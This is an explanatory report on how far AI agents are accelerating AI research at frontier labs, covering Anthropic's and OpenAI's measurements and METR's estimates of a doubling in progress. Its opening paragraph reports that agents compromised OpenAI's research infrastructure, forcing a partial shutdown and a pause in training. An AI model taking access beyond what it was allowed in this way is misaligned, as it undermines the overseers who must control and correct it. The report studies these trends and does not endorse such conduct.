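The agents themselves can also slow research. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. If more capable agents need stricter controls, some of the time they save will go into controlling them.

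### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes regular measurements of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and what the company uses its computing power for. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, when Mowshowitz welcomed his readers to recursive self-improvement.

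The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it would be inflated if those ratings were too high. But the same bias would affect both months, and small errors can't explain an increase of more than 26-fold. Unless the method is badly wrong, Claude's role changed far more in the six months after the launch of Opus 4.6 than it had before.

Even if Claude did its 26% share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the true speed-up could be larger.

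Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Reaching the point where Claude leads research would take only one more doubling. Nearly full automation is much less certain, because the last remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest for AI, and two figures six months apart are weak evidence of how the trend will change.

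OpenAI also reported in September that its research organisation got 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

Several of OpenAI's measures suggest this saved people time. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong. The number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power than in 2025.

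The agents still needed a lot of guidance. Over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

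This is AI-assisted development on a very large scale. OpenAI believes agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it gives no figure for the acceleration and says that progress as a whole probably won't grow as fast as measures such as agent use. Its data can't show whether each model helped more than the last, because the number of agents, the models and the supply of chips all changed at the same time.

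### Whether the speed-up is growing

The best evidence for an accelerating loop is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

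Kwa's July calculation, which started from lines of code rather than test scores, had also given 1.8 for the speed of research. The match is partly luck, because both figures are very uncertain, but it suggests that a figure near two is plausible for a company whose engineers produce many times more code than before.

METR measured how fast the models improved rather than how hard people worked, so its estimate already accounts for improvements getting harder to find. Over that year, whatever was speeding up Anthropic's progress more than made up for the added difficulty. But a single jump to a new steady pace would also have doubled the rate, whereas a feedback loop would make the pace keep rising.

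There are some signs that AI's contribution kept rising. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, but by October 2026 thought AI was responsible for most of it. Anthropic's own statements also suggest a rising contribution. In April it wrote that AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling of the company's progress, and in August its public report described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

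*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in private. In the version of the report it showed METR, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleadingly firm.

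The number matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from mid-July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had probably been crossed by the time METR published.

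Reasoning models are another possible explanation for faster progress. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models. But reasoning models explain the doubling at Anthropic less well, because they were already affecting progress during much of the earlier period that METR compared with the past year.

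METR's evidence makes an early accelerating loop at Anthropic more likely than not. That is still far from certain, because of the redactions and because METR's estimate is lower when it includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that METR saw no clear bottleneck. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and models had yet to design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful. An AI system that builds its successor alone would have to design such evaluations itself to find out whether the successor was better.
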